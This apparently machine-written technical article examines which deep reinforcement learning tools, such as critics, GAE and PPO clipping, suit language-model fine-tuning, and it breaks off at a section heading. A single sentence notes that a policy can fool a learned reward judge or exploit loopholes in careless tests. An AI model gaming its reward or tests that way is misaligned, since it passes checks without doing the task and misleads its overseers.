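# Which deep reinforcement learning assumptions carry over to fine-tuning pretrained language models

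## From games and robots to language models: the methods and the change of setting

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, gets a number that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. Researchers developed its main algorithms in the 2010s on Atari video games and simulated robots that had to learn to walk. One of those algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017), later became a standard tool for fine-tuning large language models, the networks behind chatbots. These models first learn from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

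PPO and related methods were designed for settings such as games, where a network starts with no knowledge and receives rewards as it plays. They add a second network that predicts rewards, a way of blending those predictions with observed rewards, and a limit on how far each update may go. A pretrained language model can already write a competent answer, and it usually receives a single score once the answer is complete. Whether fine-tuning it requires any of these three additions depends on the problem each was meant to solve.

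### The policy gradient

At each step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, for instance the joint angles and speeds of a robot. The agent takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and lands in a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, gives to action $a$ in state $s$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, $\tau$. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

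$$R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses the discount to reduce noise, although its goal is to maximize the undiscounted total. The effect of an action on rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps later is hard to tell from chance, so ignoring it makes the estimates steadier but introduces some error.

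The same vocabulary fits a language model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out the correspondence: the policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is a complete response. (One can also count the whole response as a single action, a choice with consequences of its own.)

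Training aims to raise the expected return, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. The obstacle is that the reward comes out of a game or a physics engine, and the algorithm cannot differentiate through either. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the problem by differentiating the probabilities of trajectories and leaving the rewards alone. Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$,

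$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product: the chance of the first state, times $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ and $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ at every step. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The first state and the transitions do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's own terms remain:

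$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

In practice, one runs some episodes, multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the episode's return, and averages the results. Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, points out that both quantities are easy to get for a language model, because the reward comes from whatever scores the response and the log-probabilities are ordinary outputs of the model.

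This estimate is right on average and very noisy on any one batch. It credits every action with the whole return, including rewards that came earlier and strokes of luck that came later. Counting only the rewards after each action removes part of the noise. Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ from the return removes more. Suppose that every episode scores between 90 and 100. Without a baseline, each update pushes up whatever actions happened to come up in the sample, bad ones included, and only many more samples sort them out. With a baseline of 95, the worse actions go down at once. The subtraction does not bias the gradient, because its expected contribution in any state is zero:

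$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

$$=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The proof holds as long as $b$ does not depend on the action just sampled. A running average of past rewards meets this condition, and so does the mean reward of other answers to the same prompt.

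### Value networks and the advantage

For a walking robot, one average is a poor baseline. A robot in mid-stride has far more reward ahead of it than one that has begun to topple. The natural choice is the value function $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ onward. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in that state. The difference,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

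is the advantage: how much better the action is than what the policy does on average. Weighting each log-probability gradient by the advantage gives close to the lowest variance possible. Nobody knows $V^\pi$ exactly, so practitioners train a second network, the value network or critic, to predict it from the returns they observe.

Once a critic exists, it can also stand in for rewards that have not arrived yet, a step known as bootstrapping. The shortest version looks one step ahead:

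$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

This is a quiet estimate of the advantage, because it contains a single real reward. It is also wrong wherever the critic is wrong. The other extreme is to add up all the observed rewards and subtract $V(s_t)$, which is noisy but does not rely on the critic's accuracy. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper, slides between the two with a parameter $\lambda$:

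$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda=0$, only $\delta_t$ remains. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, leaving the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than variance, because more data averages out noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy however much data there is.

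In one test, a simulated biped with 10 motors received a reward every hundredth of a second, mostly for its forward speed, over episodes of up to 2,000 steps. Each reward depended on many earlier actions, which made the critic's task difficult. The biped walked best with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, and did badly with $\lambda=0$. On a different task, getting up off the floor, $\lambda=0.96$ and $\lambda=1$ performed about the same, though using a value network as a baseline still helped. So even among simulated robots, the gain from bootstrapping varied with the task.

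### PPO and the reuse of data

REINFORCE uses each batch of experience for one update and then discards it. This is wasteful when the policy is a tiny network and most of the computation goes into simulating the world. Taking several gradient steps on each batch would greatly reduce the simulation needed, but the derivation above assumes that the data comes from the current policy, which is no longer true after the first step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) reported in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps on one batch often led to "destructively large policy updates".

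An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), dealt with this by capping the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the trust region is the set of policies near enough to the old one for its data to remain a fair guide. TRPO works, but it needs an expensive second-order calculation for each update. PPO aims at the same effect with ordinary gradient steps. It starts from the probability ratio

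$$\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch. The ratio equals 1 before the first step, and PPO maximizes

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and an action had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising the probability up to 0.12, above which the gradient of the term is zero. If its advantage is negative, the objective rewards lowering the probability down to 0.08. The limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors. If other updates happen to lower the probability of an action with positive advantage to 0.05, the gradient is still nonzero and pushes the probability back up.

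The full algorithm alternates between collecting experience and optimizing this objective. In the robot benchmark, the policy acted for 2,048 steps and then made ten passes over that data in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps before collecting new experience. For Atari, eight copies of the game ran for 128 steps each, followed by three passes. These segments are often much shorter than an episode, so the algorithm has to bootstrap, using the critic to estimate the rewards that would come after the segment ends.

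Schulman and colleagues tested clipping in 2017 on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, while penalizing the KL divergence instead averaged 0.74 at best. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because the score on one task (a running "half cheetah") was far below the random policy's.

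These agents all began with random weights, which works only if random behaviour earns some reward. In the Atari game Venture, PPO and both of the algorithms it was compared with scored 0.0 after 40 million frames. The Atari version of PPO also included a small entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the policy would not settle on one behaviour before exploring enough.

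### Doubts about PPO in its own setting

By 2020 two groups had tested PPO's components separately on the benchmarks that established its reputation. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the standard PPO code contained nine additions that the original paper barely described or left out, including reward scaling, a specific weight initialization, and a second clipping rule for the value network. They tested PPO without the additions and TRPO with them. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the additions raised PPO's score from 2,142 to 2,513 and TRPO's from 2,043 to 2,466. Switching between the two algorithms changed the score by less than 100, with or without the additions. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions scored 1,030, compared with 806 for standard PPO.

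Engstrom and colleagues also ran PPO with the additions but without clipping, and concluded that it often matched the standard version. That holds for Humanoid (831 against 806) and nearly for Hopper (2,371 against 2,513), but on Walker2d the unclipped version was clearly behind (2,867 against 3,292). Even there, it did far better than in the 2017 comparison, where it scored −0.39. The learning rates may explain the improvement. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately and ended up with policy learning rates 4 to 15 times smaller than the one used in 2017. The smaller steps probably limited how far the policy moved in each update, largely replacing clipping. Their measurements of standard PPO also suggest that step size matters, because its probability ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit. Clipping doesn't stop a single large step from overshooting that limit.

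In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. PPO's objective performed best on four of the five and near the top on the last. The plain policy gradient did worse on every task, which they attributed to its inability to handle data that goes stale during repeated passes. Those passes were crucial for learning from limited experience. GAE with $\lambda=0.9$ did well throughout, and the discount was among the settings that mattered most. The value-clipping rule from the standard code hurt performance at every threshold they tried.

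The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the unclipped PPO of 2020 still corrected for stale data through the probability ratio, while the plain policy gradient did not. Together they support the modest claim that an algorithm that reuses its data many times needs some way to keep the policy close to the one that generated the data, and that PPO's clipping is one of several ways to do this.

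The effect of the starting policy surprised Andrychowicz and colleagues most. Shrinking the weights of the network's last layer, so that the first actions were small and nearly the same whatever the robot sensed, raised performance on Humanoid by 66 percent. If the choice between two untrained policies matters that much, starting with a policy that could already do the task would probably matter much more.

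### How language-model training took PPO over

PPO came to language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is a learned prediction of what people prefer. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI in three steps. First they fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labelers. Then they had labelers rank several answers to the same prompt, and trained a reward model $r(x,y)$ to score an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by minimizing

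$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the third step they used PPO to raise the reward model's score.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons therefore cannot fix the absolute level of the reward, since adding 50 to every score leaves the fit unchanged. REINFORCE without a baseline would be sensitive to that arbitrary 50, so a baseline is hard to do without here. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

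They described the environment as a "bandit", the term for a problem with one decision and one reward. It presents a customer's prompt, takes the response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. From this score they subtracted a KL penalty, which makes the total reward

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from the first step. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into strange text that the reward model scores too highly. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the penalty is also a sum of per-token terms. PPO therefore received a small signal at every token, but the reward model scored the response only at the end.

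The settings show which habits carried over from games and robots. The clipping limit stayed at 0.2. GAE also stayed, as did a value network, which now predicted the reward from a partial answer. The discount was dropped. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get credit for about 0.004 percent of the final score. Data reuse nearly disappeared too. In each round, the trainer divided 512 responses into eight minibatches and went through them once, taking 8 gradient steps where the robot benchmark had 320. The first step used data from exactly the current policy, and the last used data that was only seven small steps old, so clipping was needed much less. The whole run used about 256,000 responses to some 31,000 prompts.

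PPO in this form is heavy to run. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, count four models that have to work together:

- the policy, in training;
- the value network, also in training;
- the reward model, frozen;
- the reference model, frozen.

For a robot controller with two hidden layers of 64 units, a second network of the same size takes almost no extra memory or computation. For a language model, it can mean another copy of the largest model in the system, plus the gradients and optimizer data needed to train it. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) estimates that full PPO fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model takes 220 gigabytes of memory with one example at a time, on hardware where each processor holds 80. It proposes that the policy share a body with the value network, and the reward model with the reference model. OpenAI instead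 used a reward model and value network with 6 billion parameters each, even when the policy had 175 billion, and started the value network as a copy of the reward model.

Verifiable rewards have since become as important as rewards based on human preference. A program checks the model's output, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against its tests. This removes the reward model from the list of four, so the policy can no longer fool a learned judge, though it can still find loopholes in a careless test. The rest of the procedure is much the same for both kinds of reward: the model writes a full response, the response receives a single number as its reward, and an algorithm from the 2010s uses that number to update the model.

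### The two settings side by side

The table below describes the plain case, in which a model answers a prompt without outside help. Two of its rows need explanation. Yang and colleagues call deterministic transitions a key distinction of the language setting, since the next state is just the old text with one more token. This slightly overstates the contrast, because physics simulators are usually deterministic too. The larger difference is that a language model's transitions are known in advance and trivial to compute, which also makes resets easy. Feeding in the same tokens again returns the model to the middle of an answer, where it can try another continuation. Training on a real robot, by contrast, would require some way to reset it and keep it from damaging itself, as Schulman and colleagues noted in 2015. Both advantages weaken when the model calls a search engine or works on a live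 computer system, because part of the next state then comes from outside.

| | Atari games and simulated robots | Fine-tuning a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random weights, aimless behaviour | A pretrained model, often with fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| Reward timing | During the episode; every 0.01 seconds for the walking robots | One score after the last token; RLHF adds a KL penalty at each token |
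| Transitions | Come from a game or physics engine that the algorithm treats as unknown | Known and deterministic: append the chosen token |
| Resets | To a starting position, at the beginning of an episode | To any prompt or partial answer, at will |
| Discount | 0.99 in the PPO experiments | Almost always 1 |
| Action space | A joystick's positions, or about ten motor forces | The whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 |
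| Source of data | The current policy's own play, with 3 to 15 passes over each batch | The current policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts; one pass in InstructGPT |

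## Does a strong starting policy remove the variance problem?

Much of what deep reinforcement learning added to REINFORCE makes the gradient estimates less noisy. Bootstrapping does this, but the critic's errors bias the gradient. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that accepting this bias to reduce variance further isn't worthwhile when fine-tuning a language model. They reason that a pretrained model, given a prompt, puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each position, and that such a concentrated policy seldom produces the huge, erratic updates that trouble an agent with random weights. They support this with PPO runs in which relying fully on the observed reward ($\lambda=1$) worked best, and they attribute earlier failures of REINFORCE on language to random or weak starting policies.

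The claim about concentration holds up well for single tokens. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) compared models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. A good model on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50, while an untrained one would have about 10,000. According to *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025), current models put most of the probability on fewer than 100 tokens out of a vocabulary of over 100,000.

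A model can assign nearly all the probability to one token at each position and still almost never write the same long answer twice. If the most likely token has probability 0.99 at each of 1,000 positions, the chance of sampling the most likely token every time is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

### What concentration does to the gradient

The effect on the gradient can be worked out exactly at the model's output. The network gives each token $k$ a number $z_k$, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$. When the model samples token $a$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits, called the score, is

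$$\nabla_z\log p_a=e_a-p,$$

where $e_a$ is a vector with a 1 in position $a$ and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is $1-2p_a+\sum_k p_k^2$. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, $p_a$ becomes $\sum_k p_k^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_a-p\|^2=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

For a uniform choice among 50,000 tokens, this is 0.99998. For two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.0198, about 50 times smaller, so the argument from concentration is right up to this point.

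Even with a strong starting policy, variance grows with response length. Given the text so far, the score of the next token averages zero, so scores at different positions are uncorrelated and their expected squared lengths add up over a response. A thousand of these nearly certain tokens give a total of about 20, the same as 20 tokens chosen uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

The contributions to this average are also very uneven. When the model samples the token with probability 0.01, the squared length is $2\times0.99^2=1.96$. When it samples the likely token, the squared length is $2\times0.01^2=0.0002$. The unlikely token therefore supplies 99 percent of the expected squared length while appearing 1 percent of the time. In the thousand-token answer, about ten tokens account for nearly all of the total, so the gradient is unstable even though it is small on average.

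This calculation leaves out the reward, which multiplies the score of every token in the response and may itself vary a lot. It also leaves out the step from logits to weights. For the last layer that step is simple. As Melo and colleagues show, a token's gradient there is its advantage times the score times the activations $h$ that feed the layer, so its squared length is

$$A^2\,\|e_a-p\|^2\,\|h\|^2$$

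Earlier layers can also enlarge or shrink the gradient. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same pattern for the whole network, with large gradients from unlikely tokens and tiny ones from near-certain tokens, provided that no layer distorts the gradient too much.

A smaller gradient is also not the same as a less noisy one, because concentration shrinks the useful part too. Suppose the right token has probability $q$, its only rival has $1-q$, and the reward is 1 for the right token and 0 otherwise. Without a baseline, the squared length of the average gradient is $2q^2(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $2q(1-q)^3$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

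$$\frac{2q^2(1-q)^2}{2q(1-q)^3}=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

At $q=0.5$ the ratio is 1. At $q=0.01$ the policy is concentrated on the wrong token, and its gradients are small and mostly noise. The variance is over six times smaller than at $q=0.5$, but the ratio is only about 0.01, so it takes roughly a hundred samples to show the signal as clearly as one sample does at $q=0.5$. The absolute size of the gradients matters less because Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

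### Early results in translation

Ranzato and colleagues trained networks to translate text, summarize text and caption images, with a reward for overlap with a human-written reference. Starting from a random policy, they never got REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. With about 10,000 words to choose from and sentences of 10 to 30 words, random text has almost no chance of earning a reward. They succeeded by training on the reference texts first, then applying REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and extending it backward in stages. On German-English translation, this raised BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap, from 17.74 to 20.73.

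Ahmadian and colleagues also count *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) among the failures from a poor start, but its results do not fit that description. Although the paper calls REINFORCE's variance very high, its REINFORCE runs started from a pretrained network, without the staged schedule, and improved BLEU on the same translation task from 19.33 to 20.92. Adding a critic only as a baseline, while keeping the observed reward, raised the score to 22.24. Replacing the reward with the critic's predictions gave 21.66.

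On that dataset, reducing variance still helped a pretrained model, but not when the reduction introduced bias. On a much larger English-French dataset, the order reversed. With some supervised training mixed in, replacing the reward scored 30.85, compared with 29.83 for the baseline. In both cases, Bahdanau and colleagues gave the critic an unusual advantage by letting it read the reference translation.

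A starting policy can be good overall but wrong about a particular word. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a trained translation model. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. REINFORCE made the correct token the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, the correct token was fourth or lower in about half of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong.

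Training the real model with REINFORCE improved its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, but giving every translation the same reward of 1 improved it almost as much, to 30.72. Choshen and colleagues suspected that both gains came from making already likely tokens more likely, whatever the reward was.

With a constant reward, the expected gradient is zero, so only noise can move the policy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* how noise that averages zero can still have a consistent effect. If a policy is split 50/50 between two answers, random nudges to 60/40 and 40/60 cancel out on average, but either one leaves the policy less evenly spread. They prove that the expected entropy (a measure of that spread) falls with each update, as long as entropy is a concave function over the range of the step. The same holds if every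 answer earns −1, even though penalizing the likeliest answers most often might seem to spread the policy out. A baseline removes the noise entirely when the reward is constant, because it makes the advantage zero. When rewards differ, some noise remains and can reduce the variety that the model started with.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test and got a different answer. When they fine-tuned a model on the data it had already been trained on, every method gained little, which may be why Choshen and colleagues saw no difference between rewards. They then took a model trained on one collection of texts and adapted it to another, TED talk subtitles:

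| Method | BLEU on the new domain |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, real reward | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, minus the average past reward | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 27.08 |

So the reward did matter, and the simplest baseline raised the gain from 2.3 points to 4.2. The last row suggests that bias is sometimes worth accepting. Minimum risk training rescales the probabilities of the sampled translations so that they sum to 1, and Choshen and colleagues had proved that the common version of it does not maximize the expected reward. It still did much better than the other methods, though much of its lead may come from using five samples per sentence where the others used one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agreed with the older work that all of these methods would fail from a random start.

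### Gradients that vanish

That failure may have had little to do with variance. If every sampled sentence scores zero, every REINFORCE gradient is exactly zero, and there is no noise to reduce. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses to it. For rewards between −1 and 1,

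$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\kappa(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the response and $\kappa(x)$ is the most that a small change in the weights can be magnified on its way to the logits. The level of the reward does not appear. A prompt whose responses all score 0.1 gives as little gradient as one whose responses all score 0.9. PPO has the same problem, because at the start of each round its gradient is that of the expected reward.

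A pretrained model can easily be in this position. Razin and colleagues ran PPO on seven text-generation datasets with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low reward and almost no spread in reward. In NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage, the model often just continued the passage. PPO reached an average reward of 0.101 there, compared with 0.537 when supervised training came first. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10 to 1,000, sampling more randomly, and adding an entropy bonus did not help. After a short supervised phase with 1 percent of the labeled examples and 40 percent of the usual steps, PPO reached 96 percent of the reward it reached after the full phase.

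To separate this effect from sampling noise, they built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained the models to favor certain labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning stayed stuck for a very long time, while supervised training corrected the models quickly. Because the exact gradient has no sampling variance, variance reduction could not have helped. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, compared with $\ln(1/\sigma)$ for supervised training. At $\sigma=0.01$, these terms are 10,000 and about 4.6, up to constant factors.

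The models were small and the 2023 tasks are easy by current standards, but the theorem doesn't depend on model size. In practice, it means that a strong start helps mainly by producing answers that earn different rewards. Concentration is the obstacle when all the answers earn the same reward, as on problems that the model never solves.

### Gradients that explode

Rare tokens cause the opposite problem. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) tracked gradients while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that replaces the value network with statistics from several answers to the same prompt. When the data came from a policy close to the current one, low-probability tokens had much larger gradients than high-probability ones. With staler data, the pattern reversed because clipping removed most of the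 low-probability tokens' contribution.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) claims that REINFORCE updates unlikely tokens only weakly. This is true, and so is the point above that it appears to contradict. In the earlier two-token example, the unlikely token's score has length 1.4 and occurs 1 percent of the time, while the other token's score has length 0.014 and occurs 99 percent of the time. Multiplying length by frequency shows that their average contributions are the same size. The unlikely token's average update is therefore modest, but it is very noisy because it comes entirely from large updates in about one sample in a hundred.

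The push can grow beyond these figures when the data is slightly old. *SimpleTIR* (2025) studied models that call tools over several turns, where gradient norms sometimes exploded. PPO and GRPO multiply each token's score by its advantage and its probability ratio. If the old policy sampled a token with probability 0.0001 and other updates have since raised it to 0.001, the probability has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the ratio is 10. When the advantage is negative, clipping does not limit high ratios, so the token enters the update at ten times its normal weight.

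Melo and colleagues tested how much of the apparent stability of language-model training comes from cautious settings. Common implementations use learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ or less and thousands of responses per update. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, they raised the learning rate fivefold and cut the batch size to a twelfth. GRPO, its variant Dr. GRPO, and plain REINFORCE all learned faster at first, but then fell well below the starting model's accuracy.

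Their method prevented the collapse by estimating from the last layer how far each token would shift the policy and dropping those that would shift it too far. It dropped at most about 8 percent of tokens, and soon fewer than 2 percent. Training stayed stable at the aggressive settings and matched ordinary GRPO on the MATH problem set with a thirtieth of the responses. The experiment changed step size and batch size together, so it doesn't show how much of the collapse came from noise and how much from overshooting. Either way, a strong start did not make the updates safe. The usual recipe seems to keep them safe by averaging over many responses and taking small steps, which requires a lot of computation.

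This undermines Ahmadian and colleagues' claim that variance is not a real problem more than their conclusion that accepting bias is a poor way to reduce variance. Subtracting a baseline or sampling more answers can reduce it without changing the expected gradient, and sampling more is easy when any prompt can be rerun. The translation results only partly fit this reading. Better baselines helped the pretrained models of Bahdanau and colleagues and of Kiegeland and Kreutzer. But in experiments by Choshen and colleagues, subtracting a constant baseline that brought the expected reward to zero stopped the model from learning, which they took as another sign that its gains had not come from the reward. The methods that accepted bias did better in some comparisons and worse in others.

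### When along pretraining reinforcement learning helps most

If some models are too weak to earn any reward and others are too fixed in their behavior to change, reinforcement learning should help most somewhere in between. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict where. It starts from the question of why methods without a critic work at all on long answers, and proposes that the ordinary backward pass through the network already does part of what a critic would do.

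Suppose first that everything in an episode were differentiable, including the choice of actions. Differentiating the remaining return $R_t$ with respect to the state $s_t$ would then show how a small change in the state affects later rewards. On average this equals the slope of the value function, its value gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial R_t}{\partial s_t}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big]=\frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial s}$$

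In a real language model, sampling a token breaks this chain because one cannot differentiate through a discrete choice. But each position in a transformer also reads the internal activations of earlier positions through attention, and gradients can flow back along that route. Asadulaev and colleagues bound what is lost at each sampling step by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t/\log|\mathcal V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. This bound is small when the policy is concentrated, so concentration has a benefit apart from its effect on variance. However, the signal flowing back through a real model is made of log-probabilities weighted by advantages, while the ideal signal is made of rewards, so the two may differ even though their formulas are similar.

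Their prediction is that the gain from reinforcement learning is proportional to the product of two quantities. One is the strength of the value gradient, minus a penalty for how badly the actual signal matches it. The other is the reachable headroom,

$$\mathcal H_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac1\alpha\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\alpha R}\big]-\mathbb{E}[R]\Big],$$

where the inner averages run over the model's own responses to prompt $x$. Headroom measures how much reward the model could gain by favoring the better answers among those it already gives. For small $\alpha$ it is approximately $\alpha/2$ times the variance of the reward, so it vanishes in the same cases as the gradient in Razin and colleagues' theorem, when all answers are equally bad or equally good.

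They tested the formula on 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 50,000 steps during pretraining, and ran 10 to 30 GRPO updates from each. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gain was about 0.60. When the checkpoint's initial reward was added to the prediction, the correlation with the final reward was about 0.73. These results are decent support for the idea that readiness varies along pretraining and can be measured in advance. However, the task was to copy one of four labels from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the right one. Because the answer is a single token, credit doesn't have to be assigned across a long sequence of choices, so the test provides little evidence about whether attention can replace a critic over a thousand-token answer.

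## Is the action a token or the whole answer?

If an answer is one token long, as in the OLMo-2 test, picking the token and picking the answer are the same thing. For longer answers, PPO uses the token formulation, in which each token is an action. The bandit formulation instead treats the prompt as the only state and the complete response as a single action, so the episode ends after one step. Ahmadian and colleagues prefer the bandit formulation because the reward model scores only complete responses, so they see no need to model partial ones.

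Under the simplest conditions, the two formulations produce exactly the same update.

### When the formulations agree

The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In the bandit formulation, REINFORCE multiplies the left side by $R-b(x)$, the reward minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt. In the token formulation, it multiplies each term on the right by the sum of the rewards that follow that token, minus the same baseline. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, the remaining rewards sum to $R$ at every position, so every term has the same factor and the two expressions are identical.

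The token-level and whole-response formulations give the same gradient estimate for each sampled response, so their estimates have the same variance as well as the same average. This also requires that the current policy generated the responses. If an older policy generated them, correcting for the difference between the policies token by token gives the gradient of a different objective than correcting for it over the whole response, as Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*.

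Take a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, which earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.4. The advantage is 0.6. The log-probability of a sampled token rises with its own logit at the rate $1-p$, so the token formulation pushes the three logits up by

$$0.6\times0.5=0.30,\qquad 0.6\times0.2=0.12,\qquad 0.6\times0.75=0.45$$

The bandit formulation starts from the probability of the whole response, $0.5\times0.8\times0.25=0.1$. The first token's logit affects $\log 0.1$ only through the factor 0.5, so the derivative is again 0.5 and the push is again 0.30. The pushes on the other two tokens match in the same way. Each token gets the full advantage of 0.6, not a third of it.

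### What breaks the agreement

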